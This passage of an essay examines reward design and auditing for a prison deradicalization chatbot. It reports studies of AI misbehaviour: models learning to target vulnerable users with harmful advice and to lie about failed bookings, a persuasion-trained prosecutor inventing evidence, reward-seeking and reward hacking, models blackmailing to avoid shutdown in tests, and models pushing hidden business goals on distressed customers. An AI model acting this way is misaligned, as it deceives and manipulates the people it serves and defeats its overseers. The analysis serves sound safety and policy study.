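Here is a small example, adapted from one in which Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist. Each week the chatbot either presses Martin about his beliefs or leaves him alone. One week of pressing is enough to change his values. By his old values, a week of pressing is worth −10. By his new ones it is worth +10, since he is glad of it. A week of being left alone is worth 0 either way. Pressing him every week then earns:

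| | Judged by his initial values | Judged by his values at each moment | Judged by his final values |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | −10 | −10 | +10 |
| Three weeks | −30 | +10 | +30 |

A chatbot always leaves the man alone if it follows his initial values and always presses him if it follows his final values. One that follows his values at each moment leaves him alone when it has one week to work with him and presses him when it has three.

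Judging the system by Martin's initial values protects those values, but it also keeps him from changing them. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that would keep encouraging a client's unhealthy habits of thought because he approved of them at the start, even if he was about to question them himself. If a recruiter had instilled Martin's initial values by lying to him, this chatbot would reinforce them.

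If a system is judged by a person's final values, it can earn approval by changing those values, which was also the problem with Frankfurt's account. One reason to use final values anyway is that people often see things more clearly in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles judging by final values, since people rate a reply after it has already influenced them.

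A system that judges each moment by the values Martin has at that moment can offset his early objection with his later satisfaction, even though this looks like a fair compromise. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases, that a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by changing a person if he would then be more satisfied on average than he could be unchanged. Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives and creates others. For example, clickbait brings an immediate reward, and the loss of trust comes later.

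We also can't use the numbers to distinguish a rescue from a manipulation, because they would stay the same if we relabeled the table so that a recruiter was pressuring a peaceful young man. As Ammann argued, whether a change is legitimate has to depend on how it happens, and the table records only how each Martin feels about it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each one either rewards some objectionable influence or is so cautious that the system can often do nothing. The most cautious allows a plan only if the person would judge it at least as good as having no system, under every set of values he might hold. That might allow help with finding a flat, but it would rule out an attempt to change Martin's view of violence, because he would object to it under his old values.

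Their model cannot directly express what a person thinks about the change itself. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, had already argued that such opinions matter. Besides the desires about desires that Frankfurt discussed, they consider preferences about how one's preferences change. Martin might want to be less angry but not want anyone to trick him out of his anger.

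Later work takes a similar view. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that a system should follow legitimate changes in a person's moral views and sometimes ignore illegitimate ones, which requires knowing what caused them. Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that designers should regulate how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, so that people endorse the changes on reflection, have good evidence for them and are protected from manipulation. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this argument and warns that personalised assistants tend to treat a user's current preferences as a fixed target. These conditions are close to the philosophers' own, but it is hard to turn them into a score that a chatbot can raise only by meeting them.

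### Models trained on approval and persuasion

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and approved when it encouraged them to give in. The chatbot began encouraging them within a few rounds of training.

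The researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible in this way, with profiles that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to pick out these users and encourage them to do harmful things, while giving nearly everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not reveal the difference.

The remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harm but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations helped more in some settings. In a booking task, the model had learned to lie that failed bookings had succeeded. The filter stopped these lies, but the model began talking users out of booking instead.

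The researchers simulated these users and decided what they would approve of. The targeting is still alarming for prisons, where many people are isolated and depend on whoever talks to them.

In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), models competed for simulated customers, voters and social media users. Training made them more successful but usually less honest, even though they had instructions to stay truthful. The changes in honesty were often small. For example, the share of one model's campaign messages that contained disinformation rose from 5.7% to about 7%. Another model's social media posts became more accurate after training.

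*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to Martin's case. The experiment used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey from 1674 to 1913. One model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence, and another played a juror that estimated how likely it was to convict after each of three messages. The prosecutor was rewarded for the rise in that estimate, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

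With a stubborn juror, whose belief began at 10%, training increased the average rise from 49 percentage points to 86. The prosecutor invented about one piece of evidence per trial before training and more than six afterwards. It also put more pressure on the juror, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". It used false evidence more often against stubborn jurors than against neutral ones, which is a bad sign for work with committed militants.

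Logical argument was also associated with larger changes in belief, so the prosecutor did not need to lie to succeed, but the reward did not distinguish between logical argument and lying. Some of the lying seems not to have been deliberate, since training also made the model worse at recognising that claims it had invented were false.

Other studies suggest that an outcome reward doesn't always teach a model to lie. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no clear rise in deception after training with such a reward, but it limits this finding to the amount of training it used. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small model trained to persuade learned to give more information and calibrate its claims better. Still, an agency that sees Martin's score fall can't tell from the score whether its system has learned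 to lie.

### Pleasing the grader

With a process reward, a grader reads the conversation and can mark the chatbot down for threats and lies. The chatbot may then learn to treat Martin well, or it may learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader judges correctly, the chatbot's behavior looks the same in both cases.

Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found a way to measure reward-seeking (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the automated grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and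 the leadership prefers finishing the task. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So what the model had learned about the grader had a much larger effect on its behavior later in training.

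These versions had received no safety training, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested. We can't infer that a finished counselling chatbot would behave this way. If one did, it might be scrupulous with Martin under a strict grader but start hinting about his release once it detected that the prison cared mainly about scores.

### Which good behaviour carries over

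Another approach is to give the model good values before it meets Martin. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) reported encouraging results with older Claude models that sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting a very similar temptation reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

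The best results came from a quite different kind of example, in which a *user* faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens (pieces of words) of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, and the model also did better on a broader check of its behaviour. Stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, also helped. Together they reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models could end up with different values after identical later training if they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

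A chatbot trained on thousands of examples that avoid hinting at release might hint at family visits instead. Teaching it why agreement given out of fear is worthless could carry over better to new situations, though nobody tested that here.

A model's good values may also not last if training rewards bad behavior. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training presumably did not reward blackmail. Wei and colleagues gave their prosecutor model definitions of honest and dishonest methods, and in some versions also trained it on clean examples. Both helped at first, but the benefit shrank as training continued to reward the model for changing the juror's mind. The model sometimes identified the off-limits methods in its written reasoning and used them anyway.

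### Rewarding the conversation

A process reward for Martin's chatbot could use the same codes that researchers apply to recordings of motivational interviewing. Software can already assign these codes, as *StoryMI* (2026) does in simulated sessions. The developer would have to reward only the counsellor's side of the conversation. Change talk, meaning statements in favour of changing, comes from Martin, so rewarding it would be an outcome reward, and the hint about release would produce plenty of it.

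Some evidence suggests that this kind of training improves technique. In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for skill in cognitive behavioural therapy, using a scale that supervisors use to rate human therapists. Clinicians' ratings of the model rose from 0.15 to 0.57 out of 1, and safety violations fell from 0.38 to 0.20. But the patients were simulated, and the sessions were only ten messages long.

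That reward adds up scores for nine skills, each worth up to 1 point, and subtracts 0.1 for each kind of safety failure. Ignoring a patient in crisis therefore lowers the reward by as much as improving one skill by 0.6 on a six-point scale raises it. Safety improved anyway, but I would not want a chatbot to be able to make up for a threat to Martin with better reflections.

<br>

A model can also learn to make its replies look good without making them better. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a counselling model trained at the health company Sword Health, using a grader that predicted which replies clinical psychologists would prefer. The grader's scores kept rising, but results on a separate counselling test peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay".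 When a second model checked for such tricks during training and wrote new penalties for them, the final test result was 3.80. *PRMB* (2026) says that little research checks whether such graders capture the long-term goals of therapy.

Some agencies will want to keep the outcome reward and subtract points for bad methods. Suppose Martin's chatbot loses 10 points whenever a judge catches it hinting about release. If the judge catches half the hints, a hint still earns 12 − 5 = 7 points on average, compared with 6 for honesty. The judge would have to catch more than 60% of hints for honesty to earn more, and training would favour whichever hints the judge missed.

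When Wei and colleagues penalised their AI prosecutor for using bad methods, its use of them fell by more than half. Its persuasiveness improved by only about a quarter, far less than without penalties. Pressure on the juror was easier to remove than false or distorted evidence. The same model played the juror and judged the methods, so any trick it failed to recognise would not have been penalised or included in the results.

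### Rewarding later endorsement

A developer could instead wait a year, tell Martin exactly what the chatbot did, and reward it only if he approves. This comes closest to Christman's test. It would also catch problems that immediate ratings miss. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which advisers with a hidden aim made people much more likely to choose the worse of two options, but people still rated the advisers as helpful.

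*RLHS* (2025) proposes something similar for shopping assistants, which can earn a good rating before customers discover that the product is wrong for them. Its method simulates what happens after the purchase and collects the rating then. This is easier with a product than with a value, because customers can check whether the product has the features they wanted. Martin would judge the change by the values he ended up with, so a chatbot that changed him thoroughly enough would be rewarded.

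Reinforcement learning also needs thousands of scores, and each man would supply one a year, so the developer would probably train a second model to predict endorsement. The chatbot could then learn to exploit that model's mistakes. None of these experiments rewarded a system for a real person's informed approval of a change in his values.

### Penalising change, or not rewarding it

A penalty for predicted shifts in preference would discourage the chatbot from moving Martin away from the views he would have reached without it. Someone has to predict those views, and the chatbot could escape the penalty by changing whatever the prediction leaves out, such as whom he trusts. The penalty would also be as large for changing his mind with a good argument as for doing so with a trick. The evidence is mostly theoretical. When Carroll and colleagues required a system to leave people's preferences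 exactly as they would otherwise have been, doing nothing was the only acceptable plan in most of their examples. Such a penalty might suit a housing chatbot that should not change anyone's politics, but it makes little sense for a chatbot whose job is to discuss politics.

The simplest option is not to reward attitude change. The developer would instead reward accuracy, fair treatment of Martin's arguments and respect for his wish to stop, so the hint about release would earn no reward. The chatbot might still change his mind. The chatbot that reduced belief in conspiracy theories in 2024 was a general-purpose model following an instruction, and nobody had trained it by rewarding it for how far people's beliefs fell.

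But whoever writes the instructions can bring the target back. Jiang and colleagues gave 15 models a hidden business goal, with no extra training, and 14 of them pushed it on customers. Twelve exploited the customer's distress or money troubles. One told a customer who was short of money to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund, "considering how tight things are right now". The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the goal in at most about 2% of replies, so developers can build models that mostly resist such goals.

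An agency can also reintroduce a reward for changing minds without noticing. If it tries five versions of a chatbot and keeps the one that lowers extremism scores most, it is rewarding the outcome by hand, and it may keep a version that frightens people. It would do better to choose a version by how it conducts the conversation, and to drop any that threatens or deceives Martin, no matter how much it lowers his score.

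## Limits and audits for AI systems that do this work

A prison service that wants a chatbot to talk a prisoner out of violence will probably pay to use a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, rather than train its own, and write instructions for it. The company's published rules limit, at least on paper, what the prison service may instruct the model to do.

### The AI companies' own rules

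OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. One of its red lines is that nobody may use them for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists human agency as one of the new Model Spec's five core values, meaning that people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves should be strengthened. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, a model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. A chatbot that follows this rule could ask Martin how he would feel in a year about having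 stored the box, but it could not treat him as someone who has already rejected violence at heart and only needs persuading.

These rules protect Martin less than they seem to. Under the Spec, the prison service is the developer and Martin is the user, and a developer's instructions outrank a user's. The 2025 text gives developers "broad latitude" and notes that users may not know the developer's instructions. OpenAI promises to be open about the important rules in its own consumer products, but only encourages other developers to do the same. The red line still binds the prison service but doesn't define manipulation, so an official who thinks a recruiter deceived Martin years ago could sincerely say that the chatbot is restoring Martin's autonomy.

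OpenAI has a separate framework for the most serious risks. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution is more specific about methods. Claude should influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and should appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. An organisation that deploys Claude can restrict what it talks about, but can't have it manipulate users against their own interests or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. The phrase "against their own interests" is open to some argument, because the official will say that giving up violence is in Martin's interests, but the chatbot would still be limited to legitimate means. Neither company's rule settles whether a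 state may choose the goal.

All of these documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models don't always comply. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's own tests of how closely its models follow the document. Such tests are useful, but the company is assessing its own models, and a good result for the general model is weak evidence about the version a prison has given its own instructions.

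### A checklist for influence

Researchers have drawn up broader lists of what can be wrong with influence. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023), in *SHAPE*, sort the common objections into five groups, whose initials give the framework its name. Here they are with an example of each from Martin's case:

| Objection | When influence may be wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The person isn't fully aware of the aim or the method | The chatbot poses as a former comrade |
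| Harm | It causes harm | Martin breaks down when he learns the truth |
| Agency | It removes options, attaches costs or offers, lacks consent, bypasses reason or is hard to resist | The chatbot hints that his release depends on his answers |
| Privacy | It breaks an assumed agreement about personal information, or is part of mass surveillance | It uses what he told a prison doctor |
| Exogeneity | It serves someone else's interests, or gives one group power over another | The public wants him to change, and he doesn't |

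The last objection applies to nearly every deradicalization programme, because these programmes are run to protect the public. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues offer the list as reasons why influence *might* be unethical. It can help a designer spot problems, but a minister can't use it to decide whether to go ahead, because the paper gives no way to weigh an objection against a benefit such as a prevented bombing.

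Google DeepMind's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an assistant as a system that acts on behalf of a user and in line with the user's expectations. It says relationships with assistants should benefit people, preserve their autonomy and not rest on "unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence". A chatbot that a prison runs to change Martin's mind acts on behalf of the prison, so it doesn't fit the definition well. But the warning about dependence applies to him more strongly than to most users, because he can't easily find other company.

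Whoever commissions such a chatbot therefore has to write further limits. Each of those below would cost the programme something.

### A narrow aim, stated at the start

The service should state the chatbot's aim in a sentence that Martin can read, and limit that aim to preventing violence or other offending. If he writes that his region should be independent, the chatbot should not try to change his mind, but it can argue with him if he adds that officials are therefore fair targets. This limit keeps the state from interfering with lawful opinions and makes the chatbot easier to check, since a reader of the conversations can mark every place where it strayed from its aim.

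The main drawback is that someone who keeps the rest of an ideology may return to violence when circumstances change, as *Deradicalizing Islamist Extremists* warns. The chatbot would also have to leave some ugly remarks unchallenged. Suppose Martin says he would never let his daughter marry someone from the other side. A human mentor would probably object, and many people would think less of her if she didn't. The chatbot could discuss the remark if Martin wanted to, so the limit should apply only to what the chatbot raises.

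In the first session the chatbot should also tell him that it is an AI, which agency runs it, who can read the conversation and what it will report. Some men will refuse to talk to a government chatbot, and others will talk but reveal little. The 2024 experiment on conspiracy theories suggests that a chatbot can say it is an AI without ruining the conversation, though the participants had nothing to fear from the people running it.

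The chatbot should not make false claims or adopt an invented persona. This rules out the repentant comrade, even though he might well have been effective. The service could instead use recorded accounts of real former fighters, with their permission. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues mention a possible case of benevolent deception, in which a physiotherapy robot hides a stroke patient's true progress to help the patient recover. But that lie serves the patient's own goal of walking again, whereas Martin has not chosen to give up his view of the war.

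A ban on falsehoods has to cover misleading omissions too. If a participant says that the other side killed more civilians, and that is true, the chatbot should agree before it says anything else. Agreeing may make the chatbot less persuasive, and an agency that judges it by attitude scores will be tempted to drop the rule.

### Leaving without a penalty

Martin should be able to stop at any time and lose nothing by it. The drawback is that the angriest and most committed men will leave first. Officials could respond by making attendance compulsory, and on Duff's view they may compel an offender to hear the case against what he did. Even then, Martin should be able to hear it from a person. Otherwise, a "voluntary" chatbot might leave him to choose between the chatbot and nothing, and choosing nothing would look bad at his next review.

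The service has to keep conversations out of parole and risk files, because a promise of no penalty is worthless if the parole board reads the transcripts. OpenAI's current rules include a version of this idea for its models. KIberblick explains that a model should respect "contextual integrity", meaning that information suitable in one setting may be out of place in another. If a user has told the model that she is pregnant, it must not reveal this in an email it drafts to her colleagues. A model should also distinguish what a person said from what it inferred. This matters a great deal for risk files, where "Martin resents his daughter's mother" could begin as a model's guess and remain there for years.

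Still, a model that follows its rules can't stop an official from opening the database. A separate organisation, such as a health service or a charity, would have to store the conversations, and the law would have to bar probation staff from reading them.

The ban on showing transcripts to the board has to apply even to men who want to share them. Some of the harm falls on men who have really changed, because they can't use the conversations to prove it. Letting them share if they wish seems kinder, but it would soon undo the protection for everyone else. The men with the best transcripts would share them. The board would then think a little worse of those who hadn't, so the men with the next best would share theirs, and before long a man who kept his private would look as though he had something to hide.

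The board also should not learn who used the chatbot or who stopped using it. In a small prison the staff will know, so the rule would need to forbid them from mentioning it in reports.

### Distress, loneliness and dependence

Martin may be most open to change when he is most miserable. If he tells the chatbot that he can't sleep because he keeps thinking about the dead driver, his distress is about what he did, and it would be cold for the chatbot to change the subject. It would be different if he were grieving for his mother and the chatbot turned the conversation to his politics because people in grief are easier to persuade.

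A rule against all emotion would therefore be a mistake. The service could instead forbid a few specific behaviors. The chatbot should not bring up his politics in a session where he has said he can't cope. It should not express disappointment when he disagrees, or suggest that he will lose its company if he doesn't make progress. It should encourage him to see his family and put him in touch with a person when he is in crisis.

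These limits will probably make the chatbot less persuasive, since people tend to adopt the views of someone they are attached to, which Kelman called identification. Loneliness is a more difficult drawback. Limiting how long Martin can talk to the chatbot each day would reduce his dependence on it, but if he has no one else, it would also leave him alone in his cell.

### A responsible person for each case

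Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues report that most machine ethicists and policymakers hold the people who design or deploy a system morally responsible for what it does. In a large agency, this can leave nobody in particular responsible. Each man should have a named worker who can read his conversations, correct or stop the chatbot, and answer his complaints. The worker can't be his probation officer, because that would end the separation between his conversations and risk files.

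Such a worker is expensive, and the low cost of conversation was a large part of the case for using AI. If she spends 20 minutes a week on each man, she could look after 105 men in a 35-hour week with no meetings, emergencies or other duties. In practice, 50 might be a sensible limit. If the agency gives her 500, she will be responsible for them in little more than name.

### Confidentiality and public safety

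Nearly everyone agrees that the chatbot should report an attack planned for tomorrow. It is less clear whether it should report most of the other things Martin might say. He may write that he would like to kill the judge who sentenced him, or that his old comrade has weapons hidden somewhere.

The case for reporting starts with the potential victims, who never agreed to confidentiality. In 1969 a student in Berkeley, Prosenjit Poddar, told a psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. Campus police briefly detained him and let him go, and nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, before he killed her. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that therapists in this position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim.

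An English case, *W v Egdell* (1990), concerned a man in a secure hospital who had killed five people. A psychiatrist hired by the man's lawyers found that he was still dangerous and had a long-standing interest in home-made bombs. The lawyers tried to keep the report private, but the psychiatrist sent it to the hospital, and the Court of Appeal ruled that public safety justified the disclosure. The argument for disclosure seems even stronger for a chatbot, because it may be the only one told of a plan and has no colleague to consult.

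Confidentiality may also improve safety, because a man who expects to be reported will not talk about his temptations, and then nobody can talk him out of them. There is a little evidence for this. In a 2014 study, the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn of danger raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. This is only one study, and states that pass such laws may differ in other ways, but it is a reason to doubt that more reporting is always safer.

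A narrow rule would limit both risks. The chatbot would pass a conversation to a trained person only if Martin said that he or someone else intended serious violence that seemed possible soon. The trained person would decide whether to call the police. The chatbot would not pass on a conversation in which Martin only wished the judge dead, but it would if he also gave the judge's address and a date.

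The rule works badly for hidden weapons. If Martin says there are rifles under his bed, an attack may not be imminent, but few people would want a government service to know this and do nothing. If the chatbot reports him, other men with hidden weapons will not mention them. The state could make the choice easier by promising not to prosecute men who give up weapons through the programme, much as the dissenters in *McKune* suggested immunity for confessions. This would let some men escape punishment for a serious crime, which victims may find hard to accept.

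Whatever the rule, the service must not promise more secrecy than the law allows, because a court may be able to order it to hand over its records.

### What an audit would check

An agency could adopt all of these limits and break them without anyone outside noticing. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, observe that a company whose chatbot refuses too much soon loses users to competitors. There is no similar pressure to fix a chatbot that harms people, since the company seldom loses customers over the harm and may never hear about it. In a prison, customer pressure is even less likely to correct the problem, because the person harmed isn't the customer.

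An independent audit could combine five checks. People have tried something like most of them, but in other settings. For an AI system that tries to change the values of people in custody or on licence, all five are still only proposals:

| Check | What people have already done |
|---|---|
| Independent reading of real sessions | Trained coders score recordings of motivational interviewing |
| The same test with opposed ideologies | Steel and colleagues ran the same tests on chatbots in two languages |
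| Asking whether people endorse the change once they know the method | Costello and colleagues told participants in their experiments about false claims, then measured belief again |
| Interviews with people who left | Seldom done, since most researchers interview those who finished |
| Long follow-up | Mews and colleagues tracked men for 8.2 years on average after a course that human staff ran |

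The readers need a written definition of improper pressure that covers threats, hints about release, false claims, exploiting distress and continuing after Martin has asked to stop. They will still disagree about some remarks. A friend could fairly tell him, "You could lose your weekends with your daughter," but the same remark is closer to a threat when it comes from a system that can have him sent back to prison. Readers therefore need to know who could act on the conversation as well as what the chatbot wrote.

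Auditors also need access to the transcripts, but the safest way to keep a conversation confidential is to delete it. The service could give the auditors copies without names and delete everything after a fixed period. This only partly resolves the conflict, because a man's story may identify him anyway and the auditors will need some way to contact him later. Martin should know from the start that auditors may read what he writes.

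### How many sessions to read

Suppose the chatbot uses improper pressure in one session out of 500. If the auditors pick *n* sessions at random, the chance that they miss every bad one is (499/500)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance that they find at least one is therefore:

| Sessions read | Chance of finding at least one case |
|---|---|
| 100 | 18% |
| 500 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 86% |
| 1,500 | 95% |

The approximate number of sessions to read is 3 divided by the rate of bad sessions, which here is 3 × 500 = 1,500. At 20 minutes a session, reading them would take one person 500 hours, or about three months. If readers recognise only 70% of the bad sessions, they need to read about 2,140.

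If auditors check 1,500 sessions and find no bad ones, they can be fairly confident that the true rate is below one in 500, but not that it is zero. A service with 100,000 sessions a year could still have nearly 200 bad ones. If the auditors find one bad session in the 1,500, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 270.

Random sampling is a poor way to find out whether a chatbot singles out certain people, as the model that Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained did. Suppose a chatbot pressures only 2% of its users, in a tenth of their sessions. That is one session in 500 overall, so an auditor who finds one case in a random sample may take it for a rare slip. But if auditors could identify the vulnerable 2%, they would need to read only 29 of those users' sessions for a 95% chance of finding a case. They should therefore read extra sessions from men who are isolated, very young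 or mentally ill.

In a small programme, auditors may as well read every session. If the 199 people in the British programme each had ten sessions with a chatbot, about four of the 1,990 sessions would be bad, and auditors would have to read about 1,050 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A second AI model could screen all the sessions and pass the suspicious ones to human readers, who would still need to read a random sample of the rest to learn what the model misses.

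### Swapping the ideology

Reading transcripts one at a time may not reveal political bias. If a chatbot presses a separatist hard about his views, each message may look reasonable, and the bias shows only when we compare this with how gently the chatbot treats someone on the other side.

To test for this, auditors could write pairs of simulated users who differ only in their cause. One belongs to Martin's armed group and the other to an armed group that fights it. Both have lost a cousin, have the same doubts and use equally strong language. Judges who can't see which cause is which then compare how often the chatbot argued, conceded a point or raised an alarm. The auditors should add pairs with lawful views, such as a peaceful separatist and a peaceful unionist, whose views a chatbot with a narrow aim should not try to change.

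Steel and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI would produce harmful content under repeated pressure from a user, using the same tests in English and French. One version of Gemini produced such content in 77% of English runs and 47% of French ones. The gap was small for most of the other systems, but finding that out required testing in both languages.

No two causes match exactly. If one group's central claim is false and the other's is true, the chatbot should argue more with the first group. The auditors would have to decide case by case whether a difference in its responses reflects the facts or a bias, and they should publish the pairs so that others can dispute their decisions.

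The results also depend on whether the chatbot behaves the same way when it can tell it is being tested. Mowshowitz quotes a rule in OpenAI's new Spec that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like an evaluation. The rule doesn't guarantee that a model will comply, which is a good reason to keep reading real sessions as well.

### Asking the people themselves

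After Martin's licence ends, an independent interviewer could show him the chatbot's instructions and some of his transcripts. She might point out that the chatbot brought up his daughter in 14 of 20 sessions. She should then ask whether he still holds his new view and whether he thinks the method was acceptable. He may answer yes to one and no to the other. An agency that reported only whether he kept the new view could use that result to excuse a bad method.

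Audits have to ask people who left the program, as well as those who finished, whether they approve of what the chatbot did. Suppose 100 men start, 60 finish and 40 leave. If 54 of those who finished approve, the agency can advertise 90% approval. But if only 10 of those who left approve, the approval rate among everyone who started is 64%. Some of those who left will refuse to be interviewed, and the auditors should report how many.

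Only follow-up over years can show whether men return to violence, and this is especially hard to do with software. The apparent harm from England's course for sex offenders took years to show, and a company would have replaced its model many times in that period. Steel and colleagues found that even on a single day in 2026, the ChatGPT app could be using a different model from the one they had tested through OpenAI's developer interface. The service would have to record the model and instructions used in each session so that researchers could at least say what they had evaluated.

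### Accreditation and outside audits

The Correctional Services Accreditation and Advice Panel, a group of independent experts, advises the government on rehabilitation courses in English prisons. It considers whether a course is based on a credible theory, selects suitable people, targets factors linked to reoffending, and has plans for checking how staff deliver it. A similar panel would be valuable for a chatbot because it could ask, before the first session, what the chatbot is meant to achieve and why anyone expects its method to work.

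Accreditation doesn't guarantee that a course works. The course for sex offenders ran for about 25 years, and was accredited for much of that time, before the best available evaluation found no sign that it worked. Experts can judge whether a design looks sensible, but they need outcome data to know whether it prevents crime. Accreditation also depends on a course staying roughly the same until its next review, whereas a supplier can change a chatbot's behaviour overnight by updating the model.

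External audits of chatbots have roughly the opposite strengths. Steel and colleagues tested the products the public uses, not just the underlying models, and published figures that people could act on. In 420 attempts to get harmful content, the chatbots produced it in full 145 times. The rate ranged from about 2% for the developer version of Claude to about two-thirds for Gemini's consumer app. But the audit tested only whether chatbots produce harmful content for users who try to get it, not whether they pressure users who aren't seeking it, and it involved no real users whose values might change. Gabriel and colleagues had already complained that most evaluation examines the model alone and too little examines how people and AI interact.

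A prison chatbot would need both kinds of oversight. The panel could approve the aim, the instructions and one particular model, and its approval could lapse whenever any of these changed. The auditors could then rerun the paired tests within days and keep reading session transcripts all year. They would also need the power to suspend the chatbot themselves, because the agency that runs it will be under pressure to keep it going, with men on a waiting list and a minister asking for results.
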